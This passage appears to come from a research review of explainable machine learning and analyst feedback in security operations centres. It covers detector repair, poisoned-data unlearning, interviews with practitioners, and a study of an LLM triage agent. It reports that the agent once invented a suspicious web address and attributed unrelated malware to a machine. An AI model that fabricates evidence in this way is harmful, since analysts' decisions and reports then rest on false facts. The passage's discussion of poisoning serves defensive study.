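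A second look would probably help less in a real SOC, because an analyst misled by an explanation is likely to misread the same alert again, whereas the simulated analysts make a new random error each time. Kim and colleagues also didn't retrain a detector. They used the answers only to update the software's estimate of the attack in progress, so their study shows how much feedback quality matters but not whether feedback repairs a model.

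### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a way to include the reason in the training itself. Training a model means adjusting its parameters to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. They added a term to the loss that grows when the model is sensitive to features a person has marked as irrelevant:

$$L=E+\lambda_1 S+\lambda_2 R$$

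$$E=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log p_{nk},\qquad S=\sum_{n,j}\Bigl(A_{nj}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nj}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\Bigr)^2,\qquad R=\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

$E$ is the ordinary prediction error. For example $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the true label and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to label $k$. The new term $S$ measures sensitivity to the marked features. The value of feature $j$ in example $n$ is $x_{nj}$, and $A_{nj}$ is 1 if a person has marked that feature as irrelevant to that example and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's output changes when the feature changes slightly. $R$ is a standard term that keeps the parameters $\theta_i$ small. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the two penalties.

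Suppose a detector checks whether a program has the unusual compiler tag and whether it injects code into other running programs. It multiplies each of these yes-or-no features by a weight, adds the results, subtracts 2, and converts the total $z$ into a probability of malware, $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Every malicious program in the training data has both features, and every harmless one has neither. With only two labels, the derivative for the tag is $(1-2p)$ times the tag's weight. The table compares two possible detectors on one malicious training file, with $\lambda_1=0.01$.

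| | Detector that relies on the tag | Detector that relies on injection |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the tag | 4 | 1 |
| Weight of code injection | 1 | 4 |
| Probability of malware | 95% | 95% |
| Prediction error | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Squared sensitivity to the tag | 13.1 | 0.82 |
| Error plus penalty | 0.180 | 0.057 |
| Probability of malware if the attacker switches compiler | 27% | 88% |

Both detectors give the same probabilities on all the training data and have the same value for the third term of the loss, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. Adding the penalty favours the detector that relies on injection, which still catches the malware after the attacker switches to a common compiler.

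Ross and colleagues prefer penalizing a model's use of a feature to deleting the feature, because the person marking features may be wrong and because a feature that is irrelevant in one case can be useful in another. For instance, a compiler tag that contradicts the rest of the file may be a sign that someone forged it.

They tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a grey square added to a corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. Without the penalty, the network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures and 55% of the test pictures. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised its test accuracy to about the 96% it had achieved on ordinary digits. In a simpler task, marking about 1,000 pictures (5% of the data) was enough to make the network switch to a different rule, and 50 were enough if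 every training batch included some of them.

These results show that the penalty works when the markings are right. Ross and colleagues knew which features were misleading because they had added them, and they didn't ask analysts to find or mark anything.

The penalty also works only on models with gradients, which rules out detectors made of decision trees, such as the random forest that detected Heartbleed. It also limits only the effect of small changes, but a compiler tag is either present or absent. A complicated network could barely respond to a tiny change in the tag's value and still reverse its decision when the tag is removed.

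### Training on pairs that differ only in the flaw

Counterfactual training examples make a spurious feature useless instead of penalising it. If a safe function and a flawed one share variable names and layout, the detector can't use those to tell them apart. *VISION* (Egea, Halder and Dutta, 2025) applied this to C functions that fail to check their input properly, a class of flaw known as CWE-20.

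The researchers began with 14,944 functions from a public dataset, of which only 471 were vulnerable. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote each function with as few changes as possible to add or remove a vulnerability. In one pair, the original function sends a fixed, empty value to a network command, while the rewritten one accepts a value from the user and passes it on unchecked. After discarding faulty results, they had 13,778 pairs. They trained the same type of neural network on 11 mixtures of original and rewritten functions, repeating examples where needed to balance vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions. They tested every version on the same held-out pairs.

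| Share of rewritten functions in training | Accuracy | Flawed functions found | Pairwise accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 3.6% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 86.7% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 70.5% |
| 40% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| 50% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% | 85.5% |
| All | 79.9% | 95.7% | 41.5% | 50.3% |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the detector labels both functions correctly. For worst-group accuracy, software sorts the functions into four clusters by how similarly the detector treats them, divides each cluster by true label, and reports the lowest accuracy among the groups with at least 1% of the data.

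The improvement is large, but much of it may come from having more examples of flawed code. Only 429 of the vulnerable functions in the final dataset were real, and about 340 of those would have been in the training portion. The detector trained only on originals trained repeatedly on these few and classified nearly every test function as safe. The other versions had thousands of new flawed functions to train on. To measure the benefit of the pairing itself, the researchers would need to train another detector on the same number of rewritten functions without their partners.

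More seriously, the same language model wrote about 97% of the test set's vulnerable functions, while people wrote about 97% of the safe ones. A detector that simply labelled rewritten code as vulnerable would therefore get about 97% of the pairs right. It would mislabel both functions in the other 3%, where the original was the vulnerable one.

The detector trained on an even mixture came close to this pattern, with 95.8% of pairs right and 3.8% swapped. This could be a coincidence, but a new shortcut could explain this result, the study's best known, more easily than any other. The result for the detector trained on 40% rewritten functions is more convincing, because that detector swapped no pairs and so must have learned something else. But it might still rely on patterns in the language model's rewrites, such as a new parameter named "user_input". Results for the real vulnerable functions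 alone would help to settle this, but the study doesn't report them.

No analyst's finding went into the repair either. The language model rewrote every function automatically, without anyone first identifying a spurious feature. Egea and colleagues built a viewer that colours each line of code by its importance to the verdict, and they found it useful for their own checks, but they didn't test whether it helped other people find weaknesses or choose better training examples. VISION is evidence that new data can change a detector a great deal, but it doesn't show whether having a person in the loop improves the change.

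*Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure for missed attacks in which an analyst has a definite role. The procedure starts by hiding a known attack among harmless-looking events until the detector classifies it as benign. Software then looks for the smallest set of events whose removal makes the detector classify it as malicious again. An analyst checks whether those events really disguised the attack, and the detector trains on both the disguised attack and the version with those events removed.

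The analyst checks the highlighted events because they may be ordinary activity, and training on them could cause false alarms. When the same software explained alerts, at least 89% of the links it highlighted in one group of datasets belonged to real attack steps, but only 10% to 13% did in another dataset. Wu and colleagues describe their feedback loop as preliminary.

### Keeping the feedback outside the detector

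*DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an early security system that used analyst feedback, did so without changing the detector's parameters. It was built for detectors that learn only from normal activity, including Kitsune. Its counterfactual explanation of an alert lists a few features. The analyst can attach a comment to the explanation, such as "scanning" or "false alarm", and a component called the Distiller stores the comment as a rule.

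The Distiller divides the range of each feature into 20 intervals and stores a rule listing the intervals that appeared in the explanation, in order of importance. It then scores how well the explanation of each new alert matches the stored rules. In one example, an analyst labels an alert "scanning" based on three features. A second alert that shares one of them matches the rule with a score of 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. The rule can therefore apply to similar alerts as well as identical ones, and the analyst can still read and edit it.

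In their main test of false alarms, Han and colleagues added ten rules from ten false alarms. Kitsune's false positive rate fell from about 8% to almost zero, and the share of attacks it detected rose from about 97% to nearly 100%. But the Distiller already held 1,000 or 2,000 rules about attacks, which probably account for the better detection. The "expert feedback" came from the datasets' labels, so the rules contained none of the mistakes that analysts make. More detailed explanations also produced more conflicts between rules. With 15 features per explanation instead of five, the false positive rate was as high as 2.2%.

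A smaller case in the same study is better evidence for the whole loop, because people went from an explanation to a repair. Some of Kitsune's false alarms had feature values around 10²⁸, far too large to be real. The researchers checked the original traffic and then the program that calculates the features, which turned out to use a faulty approximation. After they replaced it with an exact calculation, false alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, and correct detections fell from 66,597 to 66,476. The repair required no new labels or penalties because the problem was an ordinary programming flaw. Retraining on corrected labels might have hidden that flaw.

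Rules outside the detector are quick to add and easy to withdraw, so they are useful while an engineer prepares a repair to the detector itself. The lesson that Microsoft's agent stored about the benefits provider's domain works in much the same way. However, the detector still has its weakness, and an attacker can exploit it wherever the rules don't apply.

### Removing poisoned data

When an investigation traces a mistake to poisoned examples, the engineer can delete them and retrain the detector, or use unlearning, which adjusts the existing model with less computation. Unlearning usually counts as successful if the adjusted model is equivalent to one retrained without the deleted data (*Delta-Influence*, 2024).

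Current unlearning methods often fall short. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, 2024) concludes that they offer only limited benefit over retraining and are not yet "ready for prime time". *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning in the easier case where the owner knows exactly which examples are poisoned, and still found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

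Retraining only works if the engineer has found all the poisoned examples, because any that remain can teach the new model the same trigger (Schoepf and Foster, 2024). Their paper, *Potion*, presents an unlearning method for cases where only some of the poison has been found. It reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

*Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that an attacker who contributes training data can choose it so that unlearning it later takes much longer, at least with unlearning methods whose running time depends on the data. A security team that plans to unlearn poisoned data during an incident should therefore also have the time and computing power to retrain the model.

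### How repairs go wrong

A detector may replace one shortcut with another, as nPrintML did when Jacobs and colleagues removed its most prominent features. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a model's use of one shortcut makes it rely more on others. In the compiler example, a detector that can no longer use the tag might instead use the standard library code that the same compiler adds to every program.

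Penalising each new shortcut as it appears doesn't always work either. Ross and colleagues tried an automatic version, in which each new network had to avoid the features that the previous ones had relied on most. One round was enough to stop the network relying on the grey squares, but after several rounds the networks sometimes began to use them again.

A repair can also be too narrow. If an engineer adds one missed program to the training data a thousand times, the detector will catch that program but perhaps not a version with a few changed instructions. A rule that blocks one fake domain has the same limitation. The opposite mistake is to generalise too far from one case, such as treating every program built with the unusual compiler as harmless because one developer complained about a false alarm.

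Feedback can be malicious as well as mistaken. An intruder who takes over an analyst's account could mark alerts about their own traffic as false alarms, and a system like the Distiller would then apply that judgement to similar traffic. This is a form of poisoning that doesn't require the attacker to get anything into the original training data. It is sensible to require a second person to approve any feedback that makes the detector more lenient, and to record who gave it so that an engineer can withdraw everything from a compromised account.

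### Testing a repair before relying on it

The most direct test uses held-out cases in which the spurious feature is absent or random. Ross and colleagues did this with a dataset that combined measurements of tumours and flowers. Their network's accuracy was 92% on ordinary test cases but fell to 81% without the flower measurements. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. For the malware detector, the engineer could rebuild known malware with several compilers and check that the verdict stays the same. Blanking the tag is quicker, but it might produce files unlike any the detector will process.

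If the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data, the unrepaired detector will look better than the repaired one. Ross and colleagues warn against choosing the penalty strength, $\lambda_1$, by accuracy on such data. They recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error, since a much larger value can make the model no better than guessing.

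After this kind of training, a new explanation is weak evidence that the model has stopped relying on the marked feature. The penalty directly reduces the gradient for that feature, so a gradient-based explanation will show less reliance on it even if removing the feature still changes the verdict. To test the repair, the engineer needs to change the feature and check whether the verdict changes.

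The repaired detector also has to work on ordinary cases, and the team should count missed attacks and false alarms separately. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable, particularly on data that contained the shortcut, but the team should decide how much before it sees the results so that it isn't tempted to excuse whatever loss appears.

Next, someone other than the engineer should be told what changed and try to evade the repaired detector with new attacks. Repeating the old attacks only shows that the detector handles the case that prompted the repair. Even if the detector catches all of 20 independent new attempts, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a miss.

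The engineer can test whether the analyst's finding helped by training a second detector on the same amount of new data, chosen without using the finding. If both detectors do equally well on the new attacks, the improvement came from the extra data. VISION lacked such a comparison, which would take little more than one additional round of training.

Finally, the team should keep the old detector, with its data, settings and rules, so that it can switch back if necessary. The new detector should run alongside the old one for a while without being allowed to close alerts. The team should decide in advance which results would make it switch back, such as a certain number of extra false alarms per day. Switching back restores the original weakness, so the team should have a temporary rule ready to cover it. In the compiler example, the rule could send an analyst any program that injects code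 into other programs, even if the old detector classifies it as benign.

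## What do working analysts want from explanations, and do they use them?

An analyst's finding can lead to a repair only if analysts look at explanations in the first place. Researchers have interviewed security staff and, more recently, worked beside them. Analysts mostly asked for facts about the alert they were investigating. In the one SOC where researchers could observe a tool being adopted, analysts adopted it after it began to supply facts they could check.

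### The interviews of 2022 and 2023

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms in their SOC were false positives and that someone still had to look at each one. Many were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the alarm correctly matches a pattern but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database.

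A faithful explanation of that alarm would point to the words "drop table", but the analyst would still have to know what the customer sells. Interviewees gave other examples of such knowledge, including a customer's working hours and its recent purchase of another company.

They also complained about alarms that came with a single vague sentence and no explanation of the logic behind them. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine learning tools, so the complaint was largely about ordinary detection rules that vendors kept secret. Analysts had more respect for alarms from rules they had written for their own network. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that a useful alarm should be reliable, explainable, analytical (meaning it supports the analyst's own reasoning), contextual and transferable to different organisations.

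Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, asked 18 practitioners about machine learning and described four kinds of explanation to them: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address in question. Between 14 and 16 participants thought each kind would help, but only three to seven had come across each one. Only two of the 18 worked as security analysts, while seven were managers.

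Participants wanted explanations for two purposes. Ten wanted to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the security event itself. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the event. One manager, who wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, compared a machine learning alert to a car's "check engine" light, which signals a problem but doesn't show what to do about it. Another pointed out that a tool's advice might contradict their SOC's approved procedures for responding to attacks. Some worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

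Approving of an idea in an interview is weak evidence that someone would use it at work. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier explainable-AI tool that analysts used little after deployment and that did not make them more accurate.

### Highlighted code at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to add explanations to a tool for analysts who test software. The tool used a neural network to classify whether a Python file implemented machine learning, to help analysts find code that might need extra testing. The researchers used SHAP and LIME to highlight the words that counted for or against each classification, and demonstrated the result to stakeholders and to people representative of the intended users.

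Suh and colleagues had hoped that two methods would be more dependable than one, but the combination confused people. SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the verdict when LIME marked it as strong evidence against. Sound methods can give conflicting results because they measure different things, but users still had to decide which one to believe. Suh and colleagues suspect that such conflicts make users distrust the model.

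Analysts and developers also found it hard to distinguish the model from the explanation of it. Even after the researchers explained the difference, analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes automatically. An analyst who spots a fault and assumes the software has fixed it has no reason to tell an engineer, so the fault could easily go unrepaired.

The highlights did help users question the model. One asked whether it should be using words like "def" or "print", which appear in all sorts of Python programs because they define functions and display text. The model also relied on "numpy", the name of a popular library for numerical work. In a sample screen, it gave a file called "uses_np_no_ml.py" an 87.4% probability of containing machine learning. If the file's name is accurate, the program used numpy for something else and the model was wrong.

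An engineer would want to hear about these suspicions, which came from looking at explanations of the model's output. Suh and colleagues also found that the highlights could start a conversation between analysts and the model's developers, but they don't report whether anyone tested the suspicions or changed the model. The exercise was informal. They measured no outcome, don't say how many users took part, and describe their findings as early impressions. Users said that any kind of explanation was helpful and increased their confidence in AI, which is somewhat worrying because the explanations contradicted each other.

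### What practitioners would give to a language model

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had experience with language models, and they included analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them. Each participant placed possible uses of language models on a grid according to how much difference they would make and how feasible they seemed.

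Participants most valued help with text, especially writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence, the constant stream of published information about attackers and their methods. They also valued help with unfamiliar logs, small programs and training new staff. One engineer's SOC was testing automatic report writing at the time of the interview and later put it into regular use.

Most participants thought language models could not yet feasibly do incident analysis, which involves working out what an alert means. They found the models' technical knowledge too shallow and their reasoning hard to trace, but their most common complaint was that a general-purpose model lacks information about the organisation. For example, one manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because a large encrypted transfer at night looks like data theft.

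Participants wanted a language model to help with triage, which they thought feasible and valuable, particularly if the model could compare a new alert with old ones. But most wanted it to assist the analyst rather than decide. A few organisations had gone further, including a company with more than 150,000 employees that already used a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which go off when one account logs in from two distant places too quickly to be plausible.

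Opinions about the models' technical skill will date quickly, since the models improved a great deal even over the period of the interviews. The complaint about missing context should last longer, because even a very capable model can't account for when the backups run unless someone gives it access to that information. About half of the participants blamed unreliable answers on missing context of this kind, and some doubted that their own SOC was organised well enough to supply it.

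Thurner and colleagues also asked participants to rate five risks. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, above hallucination (a language model making things up). A hallucination does little harm if an analyst catches it, but an over-reliant analyst won't, and participants feared that a real attack would then get through. One manager expected over-reliance to develop gradually, with people skipping more and more reviews because the tool works well and skipping is easier, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to give it. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the model's output.

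The practitioners in Mink and colleagues' earlier interviews had a different worry. They said they would abandon a tool that raised too many false alarms, but they tolerated missed attacks because other tools might catch them. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A majority now wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms, which would bring back some of the work that analysts had complained about in 2022.

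Many participants thought seeing the model's reasoning and sources would protect them from relying on it too much. Others disagreed. One said the citations were not always reliable, and another said a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) could compare what analysts said with what they did. Two doctoral students spent 14 months working as analysts in the SOC of a large university, where most of the analysts were students. They noticed that analysts spent only a small part of their time deciding whether an alert was real, and much of each shift copying a value from one system, pasting it into the next and waiting.

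The researchers built an LLM agent, the Companion, to do this part of the work. It follows the same route as an analyst:

1. The analyst enters a ticket number, and the agent retrieves the alert.
2. It looks up the outside address in services that track malicious addresses.
3. It searches the SOC's logs for the internal machine that communicated with that address.
4. It uses the university's network records to identify the machine and its owner.
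5. It drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action.

The agent runs on the university's own hardware, mostly with a fairly small model. It can read from the SOC's systems but not change them. The analyst edits the report, decides the case and closes the ticket.

For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to analysts the managers considered experienced. Six chose to use it, on 108 tickets up to the end of July 2026. Three of the six accounted for 100 of the tickets.

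At first, the analysts hardly used the agent, running only three tickets through it in more than four weeks. Its drafts reported the lookup results correctly, but only as text, which a language model can make up. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which defeated the purpose of having the agent. Because analysts always attached screenshots to their own reports, the researchers made the software open the web page behind each lookup and capture an image of it. The model handled only text, so it could not have produced these images itself.

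After this change, analysts processed the other 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. Over the last four weeks measured, 47.9% of the SOC's tickets went through the Companion. Analysts started to use the agent soon after the researchers fixed the one specific thing they had objected to, though growing familiarity and later improvements may explain part of the rise in use.

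### What the analysts kept and what they changed

The analyst's final report reused all or part of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). Analysts agreed with the agent's verdict in only 67% of tickets and kept its recommendation in 69%. In the other 34 tickets, they deleted the agent's proposed action and recommended none. The high reuse therefore shows that the agent was good at gathering evidence and writing it up, but it is much weaker evidence of good judgement.

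The counts that Banstola and colleagues give are enough to work out how analysts changed the verdicts:

| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 36 changes, 34 made the verdict more lenient. The most common change, made in 26 cases, was to close an uncertain case as benign. Fifteen of those cases came from the same detection rule, which flags Cloudflare tunnels. These tunnels make a private computer reachable from the internet, and attackers sometimes use them. The analysts knew that students on a university network often set up such tunnels, information the agent lacked. This is a good reason to expect any one of these alerts to be harmless, but it doesn't help identify a tunnel set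 up by an attacker.

Analysts accepted all 38 benign drafts. Nobody outside the process reviewed the 71 tickets they closed as benign, so it is unknown whether any of those were missed attacks.

Banstola and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the corrections, and by one case in which the agent invented a suspicious web address and the analyst caught it by asking where the address had come from. The analysts clearly read the drafts. However, nearly all their corrections rejected an alarm, while the over-reliance practitioners fear most is accepting a false all-clear. These tickets can't show whether the analysts would have caught one.

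### Seven opposite verdicts

In seven tickets, the agent called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the case as benign. The agent was clearly wrong in one of them. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless public service that reports a computer's IP address. This triggered an alert because some information-stealing malware uses such services, and the alert linked to a page about one such program as background. The agent treated that program as if it had been running on the computer, even though it had written in its own draft that the computer's records showed no matching activity.

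The agent also looked the program up on VirusTotal, a public database of malware. The software captures the page behind each lookup, so the analyst may well have received a genuine screenshot about real malware unrelated to the case. A screenshot can show that the agent didn't invent a page, but someone still has to check that the page is relevant.

The researchers consider the other six judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when a detection rule classifies its traffic as malicious. In four of those five, the firewall had blocked incoming traffic that resembled communication between malware and its operator. The traffic came from large commercial cloud services, and no reputation service had flagged the addresses. The agent still called it malicious, while the analyst closed the ticket as benign because the firewall had stopped the traffic.

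In these four cases, the agent and the analyst may have agreed on the facts but answered different questions. Traffic can be part of an attack and still require no action because the firewall blocked it. A clean reputation doesn't show that the traffic was innocent, since an attacker can rent a cloud server. Alahmadi and colleagues similarly distinguish failed attacks from benign triggers, because a failed attack has someone malicious behind it.

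The simplest remedy would be a form with separate fields for whether the activity was hostile and whether anyone needs to respond. Separate fields would matter even more if the SOC later used its closed tickets to train a detector. With only one label per ticket, the detector would learn that blocked attacks are benign, and it might fail to flag the same traffic when the firewall lets it through.

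### Rewriting the agent's instructions

Analysts sent the agent a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets. They showed more interest in its system prompt, the standing instructions that determine how it investigates and lays out a report. Any analyst could write their own version, and they used personal versions for 55 tickets.

Banstola and colleagues scored how closely each draft matched the report the analyst filed. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines. The median score was 69.8% with the original instructions, 98.2% with instructions that analysts had written, and 94.2% with a version in which the researchers had changed only the layout. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from drafts that looked the way analysts wanted, rather than from better investigations. The comparison also mixes different analysts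 and weeks.

Still, the result fits with what analysts said in 2022 about trusting rules they had written themselves. Analysts' local knowledge can improve an agent, but it can also be too broad. For example, one analyst told the Companion that nothing ending in the university's own domain was malicious. That would usually be a useful hint, but it would become a serious weakness if an attacker took over a university server, so such instructions need testing like any other repair.

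### How much time it saved

The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. Nobody had timed these analysts without it, so the comparison relies on what they said before they started using it.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Own estimate of time by hand | Own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
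| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

The measured times include interruptions, so they are probably longer than the work itself took. The agent probably saved time for A2 and A3. If most of A5's tickets were complex, it may have saved A5 some time too, but if most were routine, A5 took longer with it than without it. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked those it was likely to handle well.

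A2 said that the agent left more time to go into depth on a ticket, which could improve decisions as well as speed them up. Towards the end of the study, A2 also said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." It is hard to tell whether that reflects a good tool or the kind of habit that Thurner and colleagues' interviewees warned about. The researchers had built the agent and worked alongside the people they were questioning, which may also have made the answers more favourable.

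### Explaining the model or supplying evidence

The two purposes that Mink and colleagues identified require different information. Suppose a detector flags the health-plan email described earlier. Software might explain the model by reporting that the sender's domain contributed most to the score. It would supply evidence about the case by showing that someone registered the domain last week and that 40 other employees received the same message.

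Evidence about the case suits an analyst who has a few minutes to decide. The analyst can check it in the original records without knowing anything about machine learning, and can attach it to the report for others to check. It is also useful whatever caused the model's output. Analysts in the university SOC used this kind of evidence, although nobody offered them SHAP or LIME as an alternative.

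But the agent chooses what evidence to show, so it can leave out a record that would have changed the analyst's mind even if every item in its report is accurate. This is especially a problem for benign verdicts, where the evidence often consists of searches that found nothing. The Companion's interface lists every query and its raw result, so an analyst can see where the agent looked. One of the heaviest users had asked for this, saying they would need to see the path to the conclusion to trust it. Someone still has to think of any relevant searches the agent didn't run.

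Evidence about one case also reveals little about how the model will treat the next one. The user at MIT Lincoln Laboratory questioned "def" and "print" because the highlights showed that the model relied on them. Information about a particular file would not have raised that question. Engineers and investigators need to know what the model relies on and how it will treat other cases.

That is a reason to make explanations of the model available to analysts without requiring them to read one for every alert. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues suggested showing explanations only on demand. An analyst could then work from the evidence on most tickets and open the explanation when the model's verdict makes no sense. The same screen would need a way for the analyst to send what they find to an engineer.

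## Which explanations improve analysts' decisions, and by how much?

Researchers can measure what explanations add by comparing analysts who see only a model's verdicts with analysts who see the same verdicts with explanations. They can measure what the verdicts add by comparing the first group with a third that works on the same cases without AI.

Many studies leave out a group of analysts who see the AI's verdicts without explanations. Suppose analysts catch 70 of 100 attacks without AI, 85 with verdicts alone and 80 with verdicts and explanations. A researcher who compared only explained verdicts with no AI would report that analysts caught ten more attacks. The researcher would probably credit the explanations, even though adding them to the verdicts made analysts catch five fewer.

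A 2018 medical study by Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, can't separate the benefit of explanations from the benefit of the model's warnings. Five anaesthetists did better with a model's warnings of low blood oxygen and the accompanying SHAP explanations than with their own judgement alone, but nobody saw the warnings without the explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point this out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, and they ran the full comparison with professional fraud analysts.

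### Three fraud analysts and seven versions of the screen

Reviewing purchases for fraud is much like alert triage. An online retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most purchases that score under 500 and rejects most that score over 617. The uncertain ones in between go to analysts, who can approve them, reject them or escalate them to a senior colleague. About 15% of the purchases in the experiment were fraudulent.

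All three analysts available for this work took part. They reviewed 500 past purchases under each of seven conditions. In one they saw only the purchase details, and in another they also saw the model's score. Three more conditions each added an explanation of the score, from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows an input through a model's decision trees and records how each question changes the score. The last two conditions used placebo explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed obviously irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address. If placebos work as well as real explanations, the content of the explanations can't be what helps.

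Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the analysts' mistakes in money, as a share of what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{i\in M}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{i\in G}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

$G$ is the set of genuine purchases, $B$ the genuine purchases that an analyst blocked, $M$ the frauds that an analyst missed, and $v_i$ the value of purchase $i$. A blocked customer abandons the purchase with probability $\beta=0.5$ and never comes back with probability $\delta=0.1$. The customer's expected future business is worth $\lambda=3$ times the purchase. A missed fraud costs $\alpha=3$ times its value. Blocking a genuine $100 purchase therefore costs $80 on average, and missing a $100 fraud costs $300.

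| What the analysts saw | Regret (lower is better) | Seconds per purchase | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score with SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
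| Score with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the explanations significantly improved their results further, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them by 14 to 16 seconds per purchase. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

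The times include an assumed ten minutes for every escalation. On that assumption, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from the drop in escalations, so the score mostly saved the senior colleagues' time.

LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but the worst regret, so a study that reported only accuracy would have ranked it first. Accuracy weights a missed fraud and a blocked sale equally and doesn't account for the value of each purchase.

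Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone, but only 38% to 41% with the real explanations. This difference could be due to chance, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Reliably detecting a fall of ten percentage points would take about 380 frauds per condition, or roughly 2,500 purchases. Judging by this experiment, these explanations are unlikely to have a large benefit, but the sample was too small to show whether they do harm.

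The fixed order of the conditions is another problem. The analysts started with the details alone and ended with the placebos, and their approval rate rose from 72% to about 86% in the placebo conditions. They may have become more lenient with practice, whatever they were shown. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts also got better at ignoring explanations, which would explain why SHAP, which came earlier, slowed them more than random features did.

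The analysts still felt more confident with a real explanation. They were sure of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases, compared with 24% with the score alone. They also rated the quality of the information much lower in the placebo conditions. They could evidently recognise a bad explanation, but this had no measurable effect on their decisions.

Jesus and colleagues reached a different conclusion a year earlier, with the same three analysts and the same retailer. In their experiment, seeing the score lowered the analysts' accuracy, and explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the purchases were fraudulent, and analysts who expect 15% fraud could easily misjudge such a queue. The experiment also allowed no escalation and measured accuracy instead of money.

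Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the explanations added so little because the model relied on much the same signs as the analysts, who therefore learned nothing new. The analysts also saw only purchases the model was unsure about, where its explanations may be of little use. In interviews, one analyst described giving up on explanations that made no sense and working faster without them, while another double-checked every one.

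Practice with feedback might have helped. The analysts regularly hear about their mistakes in their normal work, but the experiment gave them no feedback. Other research doesn't show whether feedback would help either. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI included conditions with outcome feedback, and none tested the effect of the feedback itself.

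### Larger experiments outside security

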